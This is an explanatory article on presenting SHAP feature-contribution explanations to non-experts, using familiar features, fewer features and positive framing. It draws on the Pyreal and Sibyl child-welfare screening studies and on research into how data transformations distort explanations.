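# Three design rules for showing machine-learning explanations to people: familiar features, few features, positive framing

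## What does an explanation of a prediction look like, and what are the three rules?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past cases to predict something about new ones, such as whether a borrower will repay, what a house will sell for, or whether a patient will have complications after surgery. Its features are the pieces of information it uses about each case, such as age, income or number of bedrooms. Many models combine features in ways too complicated for anyone to follow, so the field of explainable AI, or XAI, tries to explain their predictions in a way people can use. For data that fits in a table, the usual explanation is a list of features, each with a number for how far it moved the prediction up or down.

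Such lists of numbers often baffle the people who have to act on them. In 2023 a group based mainly at MIT described Pyreal, a software library that rewrites explanations for readers without training in data science. Their paper gives three ways to change the list so that it is easier to interpret: avoiding confounding data transformations, keeping the mental effort reasonable, and using positive framing.

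### From the average to one prediction

Suppose that a bank's model estimates the chance that an applicant will repay a loan. Averaged over all applicants, its prediction is 62%. This average is the baseline, the best guess about someone of whom the bank knows nothing. For one particular applicant the model predicts 55%, and the explanation has to account for the seven points in between. (The numbers are invented.)

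| Feature | Applicant's value | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | | | 62% |
| Income | €58,000 | +9 | 71% |
| Time in current job | 6 years | +4 | 75% |
| Existing debt | €21,000 | −14 | 61% |
| Missed payments, last year | 2 | −6 | 55% |

Each number in the third column is a feature contribution. The baseline plus all the contributions equals the prediction, a property called additivity. Software usually draws the contributions as a bar chart, with bars pointing right for features that raised the prediction and left for features that lowered it. A waterfall plot also shows the running total.

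The most widely used way to compute the contributions is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings among its players. For example, a smaller model might have only two features, income and debt, and again a baseline of 62%. The average prediction is 70% if the bank knows only the applicant's income, 52% if it knows only the debt, and 56% if it knows both. If the bank learns the income first, income gets +8 and debt then gets −14. If it learns the debt first, debt gets −10 and income then gets +4. The order matters because this model does not simply add up the effects of the two features. SHAP averages over all orders, so income gets +6 and debt gets −12, which brings the prediction from 62% to 56%.

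For a model with *M* features the same calculation reads

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v(S)* is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With 30 features there are more than 500 million such groups, so in practice software takes shortcuts or estimates the sum from a sample. For a linear model whose features vary independently, the formula shrinks to something anyone can check: the feature's weight times its distance from the average. If the average income is €40,000 and each extra €1,000 adds half a point, an income of €58,000 contributes 18 × 0.5 = 9.

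Lundberg and Lee proved that this is the only additive scheme with three properties: the contributions sum to the prediction; a missing feature gets zero; and if a model changes so that a feature matters at least as much as before, its contribution does not fall. A prediction can still have more than one explanation, because someone has to decide what "knowing only the income" means for a model that needs all its inputs. The software can fill the gaps with values from applicants in general, or only from applicants with a similar income, and the two choices give different numbers where income and debt tend to rise together. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the second and often approximate it by the first. The proof holds only after someone has fixed this choice, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains in its taxonomy of these methods.

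Readers also tend to assume that a feature's contribution shows how the prediction would change if the feature changed. The applicant's +9 for income compares this person with the average, but it does not mean that a higher income would raise the prediction further. The model might treat every income above €50,000 alike, so that a pay rise would change nothing. Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, asked people looking at such charts what would happen to a predicted house price if one feature increased. This cannot be determined from SHAP values alone, yet 91% of participants expected the price to rise or fall. The researchers suspect that many of them relied on common sense about, say, crime and house prices, and so confused how the world works with how the model works.

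### One prediction or the whole model

The loan table is a local explanation, since it covers one prediction. A global explanation describes how the model behaves in general, such as which features matter most across all applicants. Many tools build global explanations from local ones by dropping the plus and minus signs from each feature's contributions and averaging the sizes over the whole dataset. In *Summarize with Caution*, Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2022) call the result "makeshift" because local methods were never meant to give a global view. The average loses the direction of each feature's effect and hides whether the feature matters a little for everyone or a great deal for a few. It is also no use to a rejected applicant. The three rules mostly help explain why the model made a particular prediction for a particular person, though some of the research behind them used global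 explanations.

### The same explanation in two forms

The Pyreal paper (Zytek, Wang and colleagues, 2023) opens with an estate agent helping a client bid on a house. The agent consults a model that predicts the median house price for a block of homes in California, and looks at a bar chart of feature contributions. The paper prints the chart twice, first with the features in the form the model receives ("model-ready") and then in the words and units the agent would use ("interpretable").

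| Model-ready form | Interpretable form |
|---|---|
| Latitude 37.73; longitude −122.41 | Neighbourhood: San Bruno |
| ocean_prox_inland 0.00; ocean_prox_nearbay 1.00 | Ocean proximity: near bay |
| Median income 1.23 | Median income: $34,231 |

Both charts explain the same prediction by the same model. In the first, one coordinate lowers the price and the other raises it, but an agent can't use either fact. The second combines the coordinates and shows that the location raised the price. Zytek and colleagues swap the coordinates in their own description of the figure, which illustrates how easily coordinates confuse people. An income of 1.23 is worse than obscure, because a reader may misinterpret it.

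### Where the three rules come from

Zytek and colleagues state the three rules in one sentence of their related-work section. They write that explanations become more interpretable with a reasonable cognitive load, positive framing, and no "confounding ML transformations", citing earlier research for each. They add that Pyreal deals mainly with the transformations. Their own user studies therefore provide evidence about that rule but almost none about the other two, which depend on the cited research.

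"Confounding" here means puzzling, not confounding in the causal-inference sense. Developers rescale numbers, split categories into yes/no columns and fill in missing values because models require these changes or perform better with them. An applicant's debt of €21,000 might reach the model as 0.84, the number of standard deviations above the average. An explanation that prints 0.84 shows the model's version of the debt instead of the euro amount the reader would recognize. Two papers are cited here. *On Two XAI Cultures* (Jiang and Senge, 2021) is a case study of non-technical explanations in a working system. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022), written partly by the Pyreal team, draws on projects in five fields.

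Cognitive load is the effort of taking in what is on the page. Four lines about a loan are manageable, but one model in that 2022 paper, which scores reports of possible child abuse, has more than 400 features. This rule draws on three works. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, estimated the load of a chart by counting the visual pieces that a reader must process. Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI*, studied interfaces for people without expertise. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran experiments with 1,150 participants and found that the same explanation method helped people much more in some scenarios than in others. None of these works sets a maximum number of features to show.

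Positive framing rests on a single citation, Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022), *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*. They proposed stating every contribution in terms of the outcome the user sees as positive. The bank could just as well have built its model to predict default. The baseline would then be 38%, the prediction 45%, and every sign in the loan table would flip: income −9, time in job −4, debt +14, missed payments +6. The arithmetic would still be correct, but the contributions with a minus sign would now be the favorable ones.

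All three rules concern how an explanation is presented to its reader. Zytek and colleagues largely take its fidelity, or how correctly it describes the model, for granted. They set out to improve the presentation of methods they regard as faithful, and leave a formal check of the converted explanations to future work. But presentation can reduce fidelity. If the loan applicant sees only the two largest contributions, debt and income, the sum is 57%, although the model predicted 55%. The explanation also omits the missed payments, which the applicant may most need to hear about.

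### Who reads the explanation

*Comparables XAI* (2026) describes these explanation methods as tools primarily for AI engineers and data scientists, requiring skill with graphs and numbers that lay users may lack. Zytek and colleagues (2022) sort the people who might want an explanation into five groups: developers, theorists, ethicists, decision makers and "impacted users", whose lives the prediction affects.

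For the rules, the most important difference is between developers and the last two groups, decision makers and people affected by a prediction. A developer looking for a fault wants to see the value the model received, such as 0.84, because converting it to euros could hide the error. Decision makers, such as social workers, surgeons or loan officers, usually know their field well but know nothing about machine learning. People affected by a prediction may know neither, and they read the explanation to understand the decision or contest it.

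Even decision makers differ in which features they find familiar. In the projects behind the 2022 paper, people who ran online courses got the most from broad concepts such as "participation", which sum up many measurements. Security analysts instead found the raw network logs more informative than the features developers had computed from them. Positive framing also depends on the reader, since an applicant hopes for approval, while a fraud investigator may consider detecting fraud the positive outcome.

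### What counts as an improvement

Researchers can judge whether an explanation got better in several ways. They can ask people how easy it was to understand or how useful they found it, as the Pyreal team did on a scale from 1 to 5. They can set questions with right and wrong answers, or give people a real task and see whether their decisions improve. They can also check reliance, meaning whether people follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles, describes one scheme that similarly lists trust and appropriate trust as separate criteria.

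These measures often give different results. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 97 papers with user studies and found that explanations tended to improve people's sense of having understood the model, but had mixed effects on tested understanding. A familiar label immediately makes readers feel they understand, regardless of how they then use the number beside it.

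Ratings are still somewhat useful. In the house-price study by Collaris and colleagues, which had 546 participants in two experiments, people who found a chart more informative also tended to answer more questions about it correctly. But participants who reported more knowledge of AI gave the charts higher ratings and scored slightly worse. The effect was small, but a study that recruits confident people and asks only for their opinion can still get a flattering result.

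Which explanation people understand best can also depend on how comprehension is tested. Abdul and colleagues showed each of 398 people one of three explanations of a model of house prices. Those who saw the simplest, a chart with a single weight for each feature, read it faster and remembered it better than those who saw a full grid of curves. But they did worst of the three groups on questions about how the price would change if a feature took a different value, because they had to do the multiplication themselves, while people with the curves could read the answer directly.

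Even an explanation that people like and understand can lead to worse decisions, because good decisions depend on when people follow the model. Imagine a loan officer with 100 yes-or-no cases, of which the model gets 80 right. With the old explanation, the officer accepts 70 of the 80 correct predictions and 10 of the 20 wrong ones, overrules the rest, and so decides 80 cases correctly. Suppose a clearer, friendlier explanation makes the officer more likely to accept any prediction, right or wrong. The officer then accepts 76 of the correct predictions and 18 of the wrong ones, which leaves 78 correct decisions. The officer might rate the new explanation as more useful and easier to understand, and might even pass a test on it, while making two more mistakes per 100 cases.

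## What went wrong when child welfare screeners were shown an explanation?

The problems behind all three rules appeared in one project. *Sibyl* (Zytek, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a year of work with 19 social workers and supervisors in Larimer County, Colorado, who decide which reports of suspected child abuse to investigate. The county was introducing a machine-learning risk score, and the researchers built a tool called Sibyl to explain it.

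The reports come from teachers, doctors, neighbours and others. A child may go on suffering if the office wrongly drops a report, but a mistaken investigation causes the family serious distress and may lead to the parents losing work and standing. In 2018 US agencies received 4.3 million reports and investigated 56% of them, but found abuse or neglect in 16.8% of the cases they investigated.

In Larimer County, a supervisor sends emergencies straight to investigators, and a team of screeners reviews most other reports the next day. The researchers watched these teams for two days in December 2019. A team spent five to ten minutes on a case, mostly going over the details, and made its decision after one or two minutes of discussion. The screeners spent much of the time sorting the facts into risk factors, such as a very young child, and protective factors, such as a mother who keeps an aggressive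 partner away from her children.

The economist Rhema Vaithianathan, who is also an author of the Sibyl paper, and her colleagues built the model that produces the score. The model uses 461 features, including the ages of the child and parents, earlier reports and past court involvement. It estimates the chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and screeners see this estimate as a score from 1 to 20. The model is a LASSO regression, which adds up weighted features like any linear regression but sets many of the weights to zero. Researchers often call such simple models interpretable by nature, so if explanations failed here, the model's complexity was not the cause.

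Before building anything, the researchers gave three teams the score without an explanation and asked each team to decide seven to nine old cases. All three had reservations about the score and tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition, though one team took a second look at a family's history because the score was surprisingly high. Some screeners didn't know how to use a prediction about the next two years when they had to decide whether to investigate now. Others feared that colleagues would look at the number and stop thinking. One team said it wished it knew "how we got to the score".

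### Five ways to explain one score

The researchers designed five interfaces, each with a different kind of explanation. Each percentage below is the share of case analyses in which participants called the interface helpful.

| Interface | What it showed | Screeners | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-Specific Details | How far each feature raised or lowered this child's score | 91.8% | 90.7% |
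| Factor Distributions | Feature values of past children with a given score, and how many were removed from home | 20.5% | 8.0% |
| Sandbox | The new score if some features had other values | 16.4% | 22.6% |
| Global Factor Importance | How much the model relies on each feature in general | 0% | 0% |
| Similar Cases | Histories of past children with similar feature values | Not tested | Not tested |

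The first interface is a table of feature contributions, computed with SHAP, like the loan table in the previous section. Similar Cases never reached the formal studies because the screeners objected to it. Their profession discourages judging one family by another that looks similar, since this can lead to bias and self-fulfilling prophecies. They also worried that someone using the Sandbox could change a feature, watch the score fall, and conclude that changing the same thing in the child's life would make the child safer. Some screeners had asked for such advice, but the model couldn't provide it because it had learned only correlations.

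Two user studies followed. The first, meant to catch basic faults, had 12 participants with no experience of child welfare screening, all of them data scientists, social scientists or both. The second had 13 of the county's screeners. Participants read descriptions of suspected abuse, looked at the score and the interfaces, and chose whether to investigate. They then answered questions about their confidence, their trust in the model and which interfaces had helped. The descriptions came from real reports with the names changed, while the feature values were synthetic, generated by a program trained to imitate the county's records. Each participant got seven cases, but some didn't finish them all. The non-experts completed 75 analyses and the screeners 73.

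The contribution table came first by a wide margin, but it opened by default, and the screeners had already picked it as the most interesting during the design stage. Zytek and colleagues suggest that the screeners, with only a few minutes per case, may never have looked properly at the other pages. The 91.8% is a share of analyses, although *Making machine learning more useful to high-stakes decision makers*, an article from MIT's news office (Zewe, 2021), gives it as a share of the screeners.

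You also can't tell much about how people used the table from whether they called it helpful. Both groups called it helpful about equally often, but the non-experts reported using the model "a lot" or "a great deal" in 46.4% of cases, compared with 15.6% for the screeners. One non-expert who had no idea what was going on in a case deferred to the model completely. Another used the score to justify dropping a report without exploring the features in detail.

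### Three complaints about the table

The first complaint was that the table was too long. It listed more than 400 features, many with weights at or near zero. "I only want to see the material risk and protective factors," one participant wrote. The revised table shows the ten largest contributions, with a button that opens the full list and tools to search and filter it. Hiding a feature with zero weight loses no information, because in a linear model it contributes nothing to anyone's score, but dozens of small contributions can add up. In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek and colleagues later proposed another way to reduce the overload, by combining the separate counts of physical, sexual and emotional abuse reports into one total. This also shortens the list, but the screener can no longer see which kind of report affected the score.

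The second complaint concerned features that overlapped. The model received the child's age as a number and also as a set of yes/no columns, one for each age group. For a baby, the table might have contained these three lines (the numbers are invented):

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Age of child | 0 | −2 |
| Child is less than 1 year old | True | +9 |
| Child is between the ages of 1 and 3 | False | −1 |

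The first line says the baby's age lowers the risk, and the second says it raises the risk a great deal. The third says that not being a toddler lowers the risk. Each line correctly describes one weight in the model, but a screener wants to know how the child's age affected the score overall, and no single line shows that. The age columns also caused problems in the Sandbox, where a user could change the age group without changing the age. One participant asked whether the related features would update automatically.

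The researchers merged such columns into one feature and added up their contributions. In the example, the three lines become "Age of child: less than 1 year, +6". Screeners often referred to and relied on age groups based on child development, such as infant, toddler and teenager, so the groups themselves had not been the problem.

The third complaint was about the words "True" and "False". Sibyl had displayed a yes/no feature as a description with a value beside it, for example "Child has siblings: False". This showed the model's input literally, but the reader had to turn the statement around and then work out whether the bar beside it referred to having siblings or to not having them. Some descriptions were worse, such as "role of child is sibling is FALSE". One participant asked for "a positive statement (e.g., no perpetrator named)", evidently meaning a statement that was true of the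 case. The final version prints only true statements, such as "Child does not have siblings". This still contains a negation, but the reader no longer has to combine the statement with a separate "False". The feature's contribution stays the same. Zytek and colleagues later built Pyreal and used it to produce this wording for the same screeners.

All three changes seem sensible, and each addresses a specific complaint. But Zytek and colleagues describe no study comparing the old table with the revised one, so the only evidence that the new version is clearer is the complaints about the old one.

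### "Protective" features that protect nobody

The word "positive" was also a problem. To a data scientist, a positive contribution raises the prediction, but in child welfare a higher prediction means more danger, which a social worker would call negative. The researchers therefore kept "positive" and "negative" out of the tool and its instructions, and used "risk factors" and "protective factors", the terms screeners already used in their meetings. Red bars and upward arrows marked risk factors, and blue bars and downward arrows marked protective factors. At the screeners' suggestion, the researchers added another button that showed the two kinds side by side in separate tables. They also wrote "factor" instead of "feature" throughout, because "factor" was more familiar to the screeners.

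The new labels removed one ambiguity, but they also imply more than the model can support. A blue bar means that the feature lowered the model's score for this child, whereas "protective" suggests that the feature itself keeps the child safe. In one case the table showed a large blue bar for two parents' missing birth dates, and a participant could not imagine how that was protective. The missing dates almost certainly don't protect the child. Perhaps families with little previous contact with the authorities have less complete records and also lose their children less often, but the paper doesn't explain the bar.

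None of the three fixes would help here, because the line was already in plain English, its contribution was large enough to belong in the top ten, and it was true. In a later paper, Zytek and colleagues used this example to distinguish "understandable" features, which refer to something in the world that readers can reason about, from "meaningful" ones, which readers have cause to connect with the outcome. The missing birth dates were understandable but not meaningful. Features about food aid caused similar confusion because screeners saw no connection between a family receiving it and the risk to the child. A developer could remove such features from the model, though this might make it less accurate. Removing them only from the explanation would hide something that affects the score.

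Sometimes a feature's contribution looks wrong because of the baseline it is measured against. Zytek told Zewe that three past reports of abuse may lower a child's score, since the average child in the database may have many more. The comparison is with other reported children, not children in general. A screener who sees three abuse reports listed as protective may well decide that the model is broken, even though the arithmetic is correct. Wording such as "fewer past reports than the average reported child" could help.

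### Why screeners trusted the score

After each case, the screeners could write down what made them trust the model more or less. Zytek and colleagues grouped the answers by theme. Of 41 reasons for trust, 21 concerned the contribution table. Eight of these were general remarks about seeing risk and protective factors, and eight named particular features, such as earlier placements outside the home. The other five were about the number of factors, such as "Very few risk factors".

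Those five answers are a little worrying because the number of lines depends partly on how developers divided the data into columns. A single fact about age could fill several lines in the old table and only one in the new, with no change in the risk to the child. Once the table shows ten lines by default, the number a screener counts also depends partly on that design decision.

The most common reason screeners gave for trusting the model, with ten answers, was that its score agreed with their own view. Three more answers cited agreement with the explanation. Agreement is a natural reason to trust a model, but it doesn't help when the model might catch something the screener has missed.

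Screeners gave only 12 reasons for distrust. In three, the model had left out something important, such as that a case belonged with the police. In three others, the score contradicted the screener's intuition. Two screeners disagreed with the weight given to a feature, two found the information confusing, and two wanted more information. One of the confused screeners had noticed discrepancies between the report and the tool, which may have arisen because the study paired real descriptions with synthetic data.

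Looking back in 2022, Zytek and colleagues wrote that most confusion and distrust in this project came from the features, not from the model or the type of explanation. The complaints about the table support this claim about confusion. The reasons listed for distrust support it less well, because several concern what the model predicted or information it lacked, and better wording would not have changed those.

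### Explaining the model or explaining the family

Zytek and colleagues draw on an existing distinction between an explanation's fidelity to the model and its accuracy. Accuracy here means how well the explanation holds for cases the model has not seen, or how well it describes the real world. The screeners mostly wanted accuracy. They asked for explanations in their own vocabulary and for information about the case in front of them, and showed almost no interest in how the model worked. They didn't use the explanations to correct the model's mistakes, and tended to disregard scores they thought were wrong.

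Some changes make the table describe the family more clearly and the model just as well, such as replacing "Child has siblings: False" with "Child does not have siblings." But deleting the line about missing birth dates would give a more sensible picture of the family while explaining the score less accurately. These screeners seem to have wanted to read the table as a list of facts about the child's safety, and anyone who reads it that way will be misled by the lines that show the model's oddities most faithfully.

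The order of the features may also matter. Sibyl's users could sort the table to begin with either the features that raise the risk or those that lower it. The researchers warn that the two orders might lead to different decisions because of availability bias, people's tendency to give too much weight to recent or memorable information. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. The side-by-side view might reduce the effect, at least for readers who look at both columns.

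### Did the explanations improve decisions?

The Sibyl study can't show whether the explanation improved screeners' decisions. It relied on comments and on people's own ratings of trust, confidence and helpfulness. The feature values were synthetic, so there were no real outcomes to check decisions against. The study also had no group that saw the score without an explanation, and the 13 screeners came from the same pool that had helped design the tool, which may have made them less critical of it. The study is still a valuable source of specific complaints from people who do the job, and complaints are less likely than praise to come from politeness.

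The researchers told Zewe in 2021 that they planned a quantitative study of decisions on real cases before any deployment. A randomized trial planned in 2020 and recorded in the AEA RCT Registry could have measured the effect of explanations. It involved a child welfare score from 1 to 20 and had four groups: no tool, score only, explanation only, and both. The explanation would have consisted of feature contributions and a sandbox. The partner agency then asked the researchers to drop the explanations because they were not feasible, which left only the score-only and no-tool groups.

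*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports what appears to be the same trial, which covered 4,681 children in an unnamed Colorado county. Teams could see the score for about half of the families, chosen at random. They knew what kinds of data went into it, but got no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. Children in the families with a visible score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, so a score can help screeners protect children without any explanation. It is unknown whether an explanation would have increased or reduced this benefit, because no group received one.

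People who see a score without an explanation may guess at the reasons for it. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of real screening meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, which had a similar LASSO score with 460 features. The transcripts covered 207 reports, and the team could see the score for some of them. When a score surprised the screeners, they speculated about the cause, in one case saying it was high "probably because of the alcohol", and then usually kept their original decision. The researchers found only two decisions that a high score had changed. Some screeners also assumed that the parents' criminal records raised the score, although the model didn't use them. A contribution table could have corrected that mistake, but only for someone who opened the full list, because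 a feature missing from the top ten could still be in the model.

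## How do data transformations mislead the reader?

The overlapping age columns that confused the child welfare screeners came from routine data preparation. Explanation software usually reports on the transformed data the model receives. Sometimes the contribution is right but the value or label beside it makes no sense, which better wording can fix. In other cases the transformation changes the contribution itself, so the reader gets a different account of why the model made its prediction, and better wording can't correct that.

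### Standardised numbers

Suppose that a block of houses has 296 bedrooms in total, while the average block has 540 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely blocks differ, is 420. (These figures are illustrative.) Standardisation subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation:

$$\frac{296-540}{420} \approx -0.58$$

The model receives −0.58, and an unedited chart shows the block as having "−0.58 bedrooms". The minus sign adds confusion because the contribution next to it also has a sign. If extra bedrooms lower the price in this model, the chart shows a negative value beside a positive contribution.

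Standardising a feature's value for display doesn't change its contribution. If a linear model adds $50 to the price for each bedroom, a block with 244 fewer bedrooms than average gets a contribution of −244 × $50 = −$12,200. The same model in standardised form adds $21,000 per standard deviation, and −0.581 × $21,000 gives the same answer after rounding. Rescaling before training can change the weights of some models, including the LASSO regression used in child welfare. But after training, the chart can show 296 bedrooms instead of −0.58 with the same contributions.

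In *The Need for Interpretable Features*, Zytek and colleagues give an example from a dataset about forest cover in Colorado. Standardising the data turns an elevation of 2,157 metres into −2.87, which a reader could take for a place below sea level. They consider standardised values almost never interpretable, except where a value's relative position is meaningful. Doctors, for instance, report bone density in standard deviations from the average for healthy young adults.

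Square roots and logarithms cause similar problems. Principal component analysis goes further by combining many features into a few composite numbers. For example, one patch of forest has a value of −0.851 for "PCA 1", which is not something foresters measure directly.

### One fact spread over several columns

The forest data also records which of four wilderness areas each patch lies in. One-hot encoding turns this into four yes/no columns, so the explanation for a patch in the Rawah area has one line for Rawah and three for areas the patch is not in. In the census data used by Patel (2026) in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, 12 features became 106 columns, 15 of them for occupation.

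Splitting a feature into even two columns can confuse the reader. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, describe a medical model with the columns "smoker=yes" and "smoker=no". An explanation might attribute a patient's low risk of lung cancer both to being a non-smoker and to not being a smoker, as though these were separate reasons. It might also give great importance to "smoker=yes" being 0 and little to "smoker=no" being 1, although the two mean the same thing.

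This happens because a model can divide the effect of smoking between the two columns in any number of ways without changing a single prediction. Suppose that 20% of people smoke and that a linear model puts their risk ten points above everyone else's. The average person then carries two points of smoking risk, so being a non-smoker should contribute −2. Here are three versions of the model that make identical predictions, once the constant is adjusted (again with invented numbers):

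| Weight of smoker=yes | Weight of smoker=no | Contribution of smoker=yes being 0 | Contribution of smoker=no being 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 5 | −5 | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| 15 | 5 | −3 | +1 | −2 |

With the weights in the bottom row, the chart shows a patient that not smoking raised the risk by one point. That line is arithmetically correct, but only the total is meaningful to the patient. The table assumes the software fills gaps with values from people in general. If the software used only similar people, both columns would get −1 every time, because the value in one column determines the value in the other.

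Splitting a feature can also make it look unimportant. Occupation might matter a lot overall, but when its effect is spread over 15 columns, each column's contribution could be too small to make a list of the ten largest.

The software calculates contributions by inventing cases that mix the person's values with values from elsewhere. This creates another problem if it treats one-hot columns as unrelated, because some invented cases then have two occupations and others have none. The model wasn't trained on anyone with two occupations, so its predictions for such a case may be strange, and the software uses those predictions to calculate the contributions. Patel describes this problem in LIME, an alternative to SHAP that fits a simple linear model to the predictions for invented cases near the real one.

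### Ranges in place of numbers

Binning replaces a number with a range. It can make a feature easier to understand when the ranges match distinctions readers already use, as the screeners' age groups did. Zytek and colleagues call this semantic binning. In the forest example, it turns elevation into ecological zones such as "foothills" and "subalpine".

Developers often set the boundaries between categories by a statistical rule, such as making every range equally wide. In the forest data, this rule defines "medium" elevation as 2,525 to 3,192 metres, though neither boundary means anything to a forester. Two patches whose elevations differ by 600 metres can both be labelled "medium", while two that differ by only a few metres get different labels if a boundary falls between them.

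An explanation may show ranges that the model never used. By default, LIME's software for tabular data divides every continuous feature into four ranges before it fits its linear model, so a chart can show an age range even though the model being explained received the exact age.

### Values that nobody measured

Many models can't accept missing values, so developers fill them in with estimates, a step called imputation. Suppose a bank has no income on file for an applicant and enters the average, €40,000. In the kind of linear model described earlier, a feature at its average contributes exactly zero. The applicant reads that an income of €40,000 made no difference, when the bank didn't know their income.

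Zytek and colleagues came across this problem while working with six experts who monitor satellites for faults. Their tool plotted sensor readings over time without distinguishing real readings from filled-in ones. This confused the experts, who asked for the tool to mark the filled-in values.

An explanation becomes harder to read when a missing value itself contains information. *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2023) examined a dataset used to predict deaths from pneumonia. Heart rate was missing for 91% of the patients, apparently because their heart rates were normal and went unrecorded, and the dataset listed these missing values as zero. The researchers trained a model that learns a separate curve for each feature, and its curve for heart rate showed the lowest risk at zero.

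A contribution chart for a typical patient would therefore show "Heart rate: 0" as a reason for lower risk. A doctor would find this absurd, though it describes the model correctly. Showing "not recorded" instead of 0 would make sense, at least to a doctor who knows that staff often leave out normal readings.

It would not make the model safe. The data contained no patients with heart rates between 38 and 125, so the model filled that range with a flat line at a raised level of risk. If a hospital began recording normal heart rates, a patient with a healthy 80 would get a higher predicted risk of death. Earlier users of the dataset had not noticed the problem. Chen and colleagues expect most other kinds of model to make the same mistake.

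### Places and signals

Latitude and longitude are hard to read because neither number identifies a place by itself. In the house-price example, one coordinate raised the price and the other lowered it. To calculate the two contributions, the software may combine the block's latitude with another block's longitude, and the reverse. The block is near San Francisco Bay, at a latitude of 37.73. Combining that latitude with a longitude from San Diego gives a point in the Nevada desert, while combining San Diego's latitude with the block's longitude gives a point in the Pacific. The model predicts a house price for both points, and these prices affect how the software divides the effect of location between the coordinates.

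Condensing a long record into one number can also hide details the reader needs. Zytek and colleagues worked with six clinicians, averaging 17.5 years of experience, on a model that predicted complications after heart surgery. Some of its features were summaries, such as a patient's mean heart rate. A mean of 80 could come from a steady pulse or one that swung between 50 and 110, and a clinician would want to know which. The researchers found such features less interpretable than the original signal, and their tool displayed the signal alongside the feature contributions.

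The security analysts mentioned earlier had a similar reason for preferring raw network logs. They were looking for malicious software that generates a long list of web domains and tries them one after another until it reaches one the attacker has registered. The model used summary features such as the number of failed lookups and the randomness of the domain names. Many failed lookups are suspicious, but to decide whether there was an attack, the analysts had to see which domains the machine had tried.

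### Ten properties of a feature

Some people prefer features that combine several measurements. For example, the "participation" measure that suited people who ran online courses might combine hours of video watched with homework attempts. Zytek and colleagues concluded that "interpretable" was too vague to help developers choose features, and proposed a taxonomy of ten more specific properties. Most of the examples below are theirs, and several concern a model that predicts a car's top speed.

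| Property | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Correlates with the outcome the model predicts | Horsepower |
| Model-compatible | Has a type and format that the model accepts without an error | A yes/no column for "blue", where the model can't accept the word |
| Model-ready | Has the final format that developers used to train the model | Normalised horsepower |
| Readable | Uses words and codes that the reader knows | "Age", but not "x12" |
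| Human-worded | Uses the wording most natural to the reader | "Gender: male", but not "gender is male: true" |
| Understandable | Refers to something in the world that the reader can reason about | Age, but perhaps not the logarithm of humidity |
| Meaningful | Gives readers reason to believe that it relates to the outcome | Horsepower, but not colour |
| Abstract concept | Combines measurements into a broader idea, usually by an expert's formula | Participation in a course |
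| Trackable | Can be traced to the raw data, with any filled-in values marked | Mean heart rate shown with the recorded signal |
| Simulatable | Gives readers enough information to recalculate it from the raw data | "Total miles travelled per year", but not "yearly miles travelled", which could be an average or a trend |

Some properties of a feature require others. A human-worded feature must be readable, a model-ready one must be model-compatible, and a simulatable one must be trackable. Apart from these requirements, a feature can have almost any combination of properties. "Normalised horsepower" is readable and clearly related to speed, but it isn't a quantity drivers can reason about. An overall "quality" score for a car is easy to talk about, but a reader who sees only the score can't trace it back to the data.

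The taxonomy helps explain why the five projects needed different solutions. Child welfare screeners needed clearer wording, course staff needed abstract concepts, security analysts and clinicians needed a connection to the raw data, and satellite experts needed to know which data was real. Clearer wording alone would have helped the screeners but done little for the other groups.

The researchers drew the ten properties from their own projects and call the list partial. They did not test whether people understand explanations better when features have more of these properties. They also deliberately left out whether a feature causes the outcome and whether a person can change the feature. A rejected loan applicant might care about these more than anything in the table.

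Zytek and colleagues had little earlier work to build on. They searched 19 leading conferences and journals for papers since 2015 that mentioned machine learning and interpretable features or an equivalent phrase. They found 106, compared with 13,104 that mentioned machine learning and features of any kind. Of the 106 papers, 49 described their method as producing interpretable features, but only 18 of those gave any definition. Just 26 papers had concrete insights that applied to tabular data.

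Seven papers defined interpretable features as those that humans had selected or designed, or similar ones. The child welfare model's features met that definition, since people had chosen them by hand and described them in ordinary language, but they still caused trouble. Only one paper measured interpretability directly with users. It gave 35 online workers the formula for each feature and asked them to calculate new values, which tests whether a feature is simulatable but provides little evidence about the other properties.

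The other work behind the Pyreal paper's rule on transformations is *On Two XAI Cultures* (Jiang and Senge, 2021). It argues that people who are not AI experts are the main audience for AI systems in practice, yet can understand little of what XAI produces. It describes two cultures with different expectations, goals and forms of explanation. This only indirectly supports avoiding confounding transformations, because the gap it describes between AI experts and everyone else concerns explanations in general.

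### When the contribution itself changes

A transformation can change the size of a feature's contribution as well as its value and label. Hwang and colleagues trained a model on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then explained its prediction for one person twice. The first explanation used the person's exact age. For the second, they sorted ages into 12 ranges of equal width and replaced each age with the median age in its range. The model's trained parameters stayed the same, but the size of age's contribution fell from 0.99 to 0.37, and age dropped from the most important feature to the fifth.

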